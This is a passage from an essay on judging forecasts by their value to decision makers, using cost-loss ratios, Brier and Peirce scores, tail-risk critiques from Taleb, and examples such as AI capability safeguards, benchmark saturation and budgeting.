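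Both forecasters also pass Merton's test, with Peirce scores of 0.49 for A and 0.40 for B. Richardson shows that this score is the largest share of a perfect forecast's value that any decision maker can get from the calls, and that only someone whose cost–loss ratio equals the event's base rate, here 35 percent, gets that much. In his example of rain forecasts five days ahead, users with a ratio near 0.3 got up to 40 percent of the value of perfect forecasts, while those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got nothing.

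Forecasters who predict direction can help more people by giving probabilities, because each user can then act at the probability that matches their own cost-loss ratio. In Richardson's example, probability forecasts were at least as valuable to every user as yes-or-no forecasts, and they helped a much wider range of users.

A forecaster who can predict only the size of departures from the trend can also help. Suppose the company measures capability on an index, and the trend puts the next model 4 points below the level that requires safeguards. The forecaster doesn't know whether the model will land above or below the trend, but she knows how large the departures tend to be. If they are normally distributed around the trend, the chance of crossing that level is 34 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points and 2 percent with a standard deviation of 2 points. With a cost–loss ratio of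 20 percent, the company should build the safeguards in the first case but not in the second.

Another forecaster might always be able to tell whether a model will land above or below the trend, but not by how much. If this forecaster predicts "below", the model will not cross the level, because the level lies above the trend. If the prediction is "above", the chance of crossing is 69 percent when departures are typically large and 5 percent when they are small, so the company still needs the first forecaster. If the second forecaster could instead predict whether the model would land above or below the level itself, the company would need no other forecast. When a decision depends on crossing a threshold, it is therefore most useful to predict direction relative to that threshold.

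### When the loss grows with the event

In the safeguard example, every unprotected crossing causes a loss of 5, but in many decisions the loss depends on how large the change is. Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2009), in *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts*, suggest valuing directional forecasts by both the direction and size of the actual change, so that a correct warning of a large rise counts for more than a correct warning of a small one. The forecaster still supplies only a direction, so she can't ruin her record with an absurdly large number, as she could under squared error. This approach resembles the profit measures that Leitch and Tanner used, and it suits users who act on direction but gain or lose according to size.

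Scoring direction alone doesn't suit users who have to decide how much protection to buy. Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguish "binaries", which have a yes-or-no payoff, from "vanilla" exposures, whose payoff varies with the outcome. They argue that most real exposures are vanilla and that protecting against them with yes-or-no bets can be disastrous. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, gives the example of a trader who tells his boss that the market will probably rise but bets that it will fall, because a fall could be very large.

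Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give a formula for the part of a loss that a single yes-or-no question leaves out. If *X* is the size of the loss and *K* is a threshold, then

expected loss from events above *K* = *K* × P(*X* > *K*) + ∫<sub>*K*</sub><sup>∞</sup> P(*X* > *x*) d*x*

The first term counts every event above the threshold as if it were the size of the threshold. The second adds the amount by which events exceed it. The probability of passing *K* can fall while the expected loss rises, if fewer events pass the threshold but those that do are much larger. A forecaster who correctly predicted the fall in probability could then lead someone to reduce their protection when the expected loss was rising.

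A defender of yes-or-no questions can reply that the second term is itself made up of yes-or-no probabilities, one for each higher threshold, so enough thresholds should approximate any exposure. This works well for a benchmark score between 0 and 100. With questions at every tenth point, an analyst can treat each outcome as the midpoint of its ten-point band, and the estimated average score will be off by at most 5 points.

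The approximation fails when losses have no practical upper limit, because they can always exceed the highest threshold. Suppose two forecasters agree about the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks at every threshold up to $100 billion, and both give a 0.1 percent chance of more than that. Beyond $100 billion, the first thinks each doubling of the damage cuts the probability to an eighth, while the second thinks it cuts the probability to slightly less than half.

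| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of more than $100 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of more than $200 billion | 0.013% | 0.047% |
| Expected loss from events above $100 billion | $0.15 billion | $1.1 billion |

An insurer should charge about seven times as much for these events if the second forecaster is right. A question at $200 billion would reveal the disagreement, but outcomes would almost never show who was right, because even the second forecaster expects such a loss only about once in 2,100 tries. If the probability fell by half or less with each doubling of the loss, the expected loss would be infinite unless something capped the damage. Taleb and colleagues believe that pandemics and wars belong to this class.

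Asking for full distributions doesn't solve the scoring problem. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that proper scoring rules can fail to detect arbitrarily large differences in tail behavior. A forecast can describe the most extreme events completely wrongly and still have an expected score almost as good as the best possible one. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) adds a theorem that strengthens doubts about using these rules to assess tails.

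Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) defend forecasting tournaments against Taleb in *False Dichotomy Alert*. They say that the tournaments were never meant to measure extreme risks. The organizers chose questions on events that experts considered 10 to 90 percent likely, so that forecasters could learn from the answers. Nobody knows how far the resulting skill extends to rarer events, and Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefits of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. They accept that forecasters should give full probability distributions for extreme risks. They also argue that society can't prepare for every imaginable catastrophe, so choosing which ones to prepare for requires probability judgments, whether or not anyone states them.

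Taleb and colleagues ask whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict from 15 to 17 percent could make any practical difference. Under the cost–loss rule, it changes the best decision only for someone whose cost–loss ratio lies between those two figures. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a president who raises his estimate of the chance of a pandemic from 1 to 10 percent, which would change the best decision for anyone with a ratio in that much wider range.

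### Matching AI decisions to skills

Taleb's criticism is strongest for decisions about how much to spend against an open-ended loss. Many decisions about AI are of other kinds:

| Decision | Forecast needed | Main skill |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare safeguards for a capability level | chance of crossing it by a date | direction relative to that level |
| Build a harder test | when scores on the old one will approach the maximum | timing and size |
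| Budget computing power or staff | full distribution of demand | size |
| Investigate a misbehavior rate | chance that it has got worse | direction first, then size |

Government planning can also depend on direction relative to a fixed level. Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials agree in advance on events that would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Officials who adopt that trigger need to know the probability that the share will pass 50 percent by a given date. Whether it then reaches 55 or 80 percent matters only for what they do next.

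A forecast that scores will rise is of little help in deciding when to start building a harder test, because that depends on how fast they rise. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 60 percent, the benchmark stops being useful at 90, and a replacement takes a year to build. The designers can wait two years if scores rise by 10 points a year, but have to start now if they rise by 30. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so there may be little time to watch the trend first. When ARC-AGI-3 scores jumped in 2026, for example, anyone who had planned to start on a successor when scores reached 20 percent would have had hardly any warning.

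For budgets, the best choice depends on the cost of having too little compared with the cost of having too much. Ehm and colleagues discuss a loss function that describes this choice. If the budget is *x* and the amount needed turns out to be *y*, the loss is

α(*y* − *x*) if the budget is too small, and (1 − α)(*x* − *y*) if it is too large

A planner minimizes expected loss by choosing the budget that has a probability α of covering the amount needed. If a shortage costs four times as much per unit as a surplus, α is 0.8, so the planner should budget for the 80th percentile of the forecast.

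Cotra's 2026 revenue forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. A supplier whose sales depend on those companies' revenue should plan for $300 billion if a shortage costs it four times as much as a surplus, and for $60 billion if a surplus costs it four times as much as a shortage. Both figures are well above the previous year's $30.4 billion, so knowing that revenue would rise wouldn't help the supplier choose between them.

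With misbehavior rates, direction matters first because investigating usually takes little effort. Suppose missing a real worsening is 20 times as bad as having to investigate. The team should then investigate whenever the chance of a worsening exceeds 5 percent, even if the rate has probably stayed the same or fallen. Size matters when the team decides how to respond. If the rate has risen from 3 to 4 percent, closer monitoring may be enough, whereas a rise to 30 percent could justify delaying a release.

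### Whose costs count

The main objection to scoring forecasts by their effect on decisions is that the people affected have different costs. In the safeguard example, an unprotected crossing costs the company 5. If it also does 45 of harm to the public, the total loss is 50, and the cost–loss ratio falls from 20 to 2 percent. At any probability between 2 and 20 percent, the company would lose money by building safeguards that the public would want. Sarma and colleagues expect a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast to weigh security against innovation differently.

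The choice of costs can also affect who wins a tournament. Forecaster A was more useful when safeguards cost 1 and forecaster B when they cost 3, so an organizer who picked the cost after seeing the results could declare either one the winner.

The usual reply is to report results over a range of cost–loss ratios. The Brier score already does this in a sense, because it is twice the average avoidable expense over all ratios from 0 to 1, with the loss set at 1. Suppose the forecast is 35 percent and the model does cross. Everyone with a ratio below 0.35 has built safeguards and has no avoidable expense. Anyone with a higher ratio *c* has not built them and loses 1 instead of *c*, so their avoidable expense is 1 − *c*. The average over the whole range is 0.21125. Twice that is 0.4225, which equals the ordinary Brier score, (0.35 − 1)².

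Ehm and colleagues extend the point to every proper score for yes-or-no events. Each score is a weighted average over cost–loss ratios, and only the weights differ. The Brier score weights all ratios equally, while the log score gives extra weight to ratios near 0 and 1. An organizer who adopts either score therefore makes an assumption about users' cost–loss ratios, whether or not they intend to.

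Equal weights are probably a poor assumption where precautions cost much less than the disasters they guard against. Richardson reports forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on about 2 percent of occasions. Their Brier skill was only 0.06 because most possible users had cost-loss ratios too high to benefit, but users with very low ratios got up to about 60 percent of the value of a perfect forecast. Forecasts of rare AI dangers could also have very low Brier skill and still be valuable to people whose potential losses far exceed the cost of precautions.

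Medical researchers have criticized the Brier score because it includes ratios that no doctor would consider plausible. Flores and colleagues propose a version that averages only over a chosen range of ratios, such as 5 to 20 percent. This restricted score no longer distinguishes between some forecasts. If everyone's ratio is between 10 and 30 percent, forecasts of 35 and 90 percent both lead everyone to build safeguards, so they get the same score whatever happens. That is reasonable for this decision, but it would hide serious overconfidence from anyone who later used the forecasts for a different decision.

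Ehm and colleagues' threshold plots avoid averaging by showing the results at each ratio. Doctors use a similar plot, the decision curve, to compare ways of predicting disease. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) compares it with the Brier curve, which has the same horizontal axis. Only the Brier curve also gives a sensible total, because the area under it is the Brier score, while the area under a decision curve has no meaningful interpretation.

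If two forecasters' curves cross within the plausible range, people with different costs may disagree about who was more useful, and no score will resolve the disagreement. Someone also has to choose the range. A range of 5 to 20 percent would include the company in the safeguard example but leave out the public, whose ratio is 2 percent.
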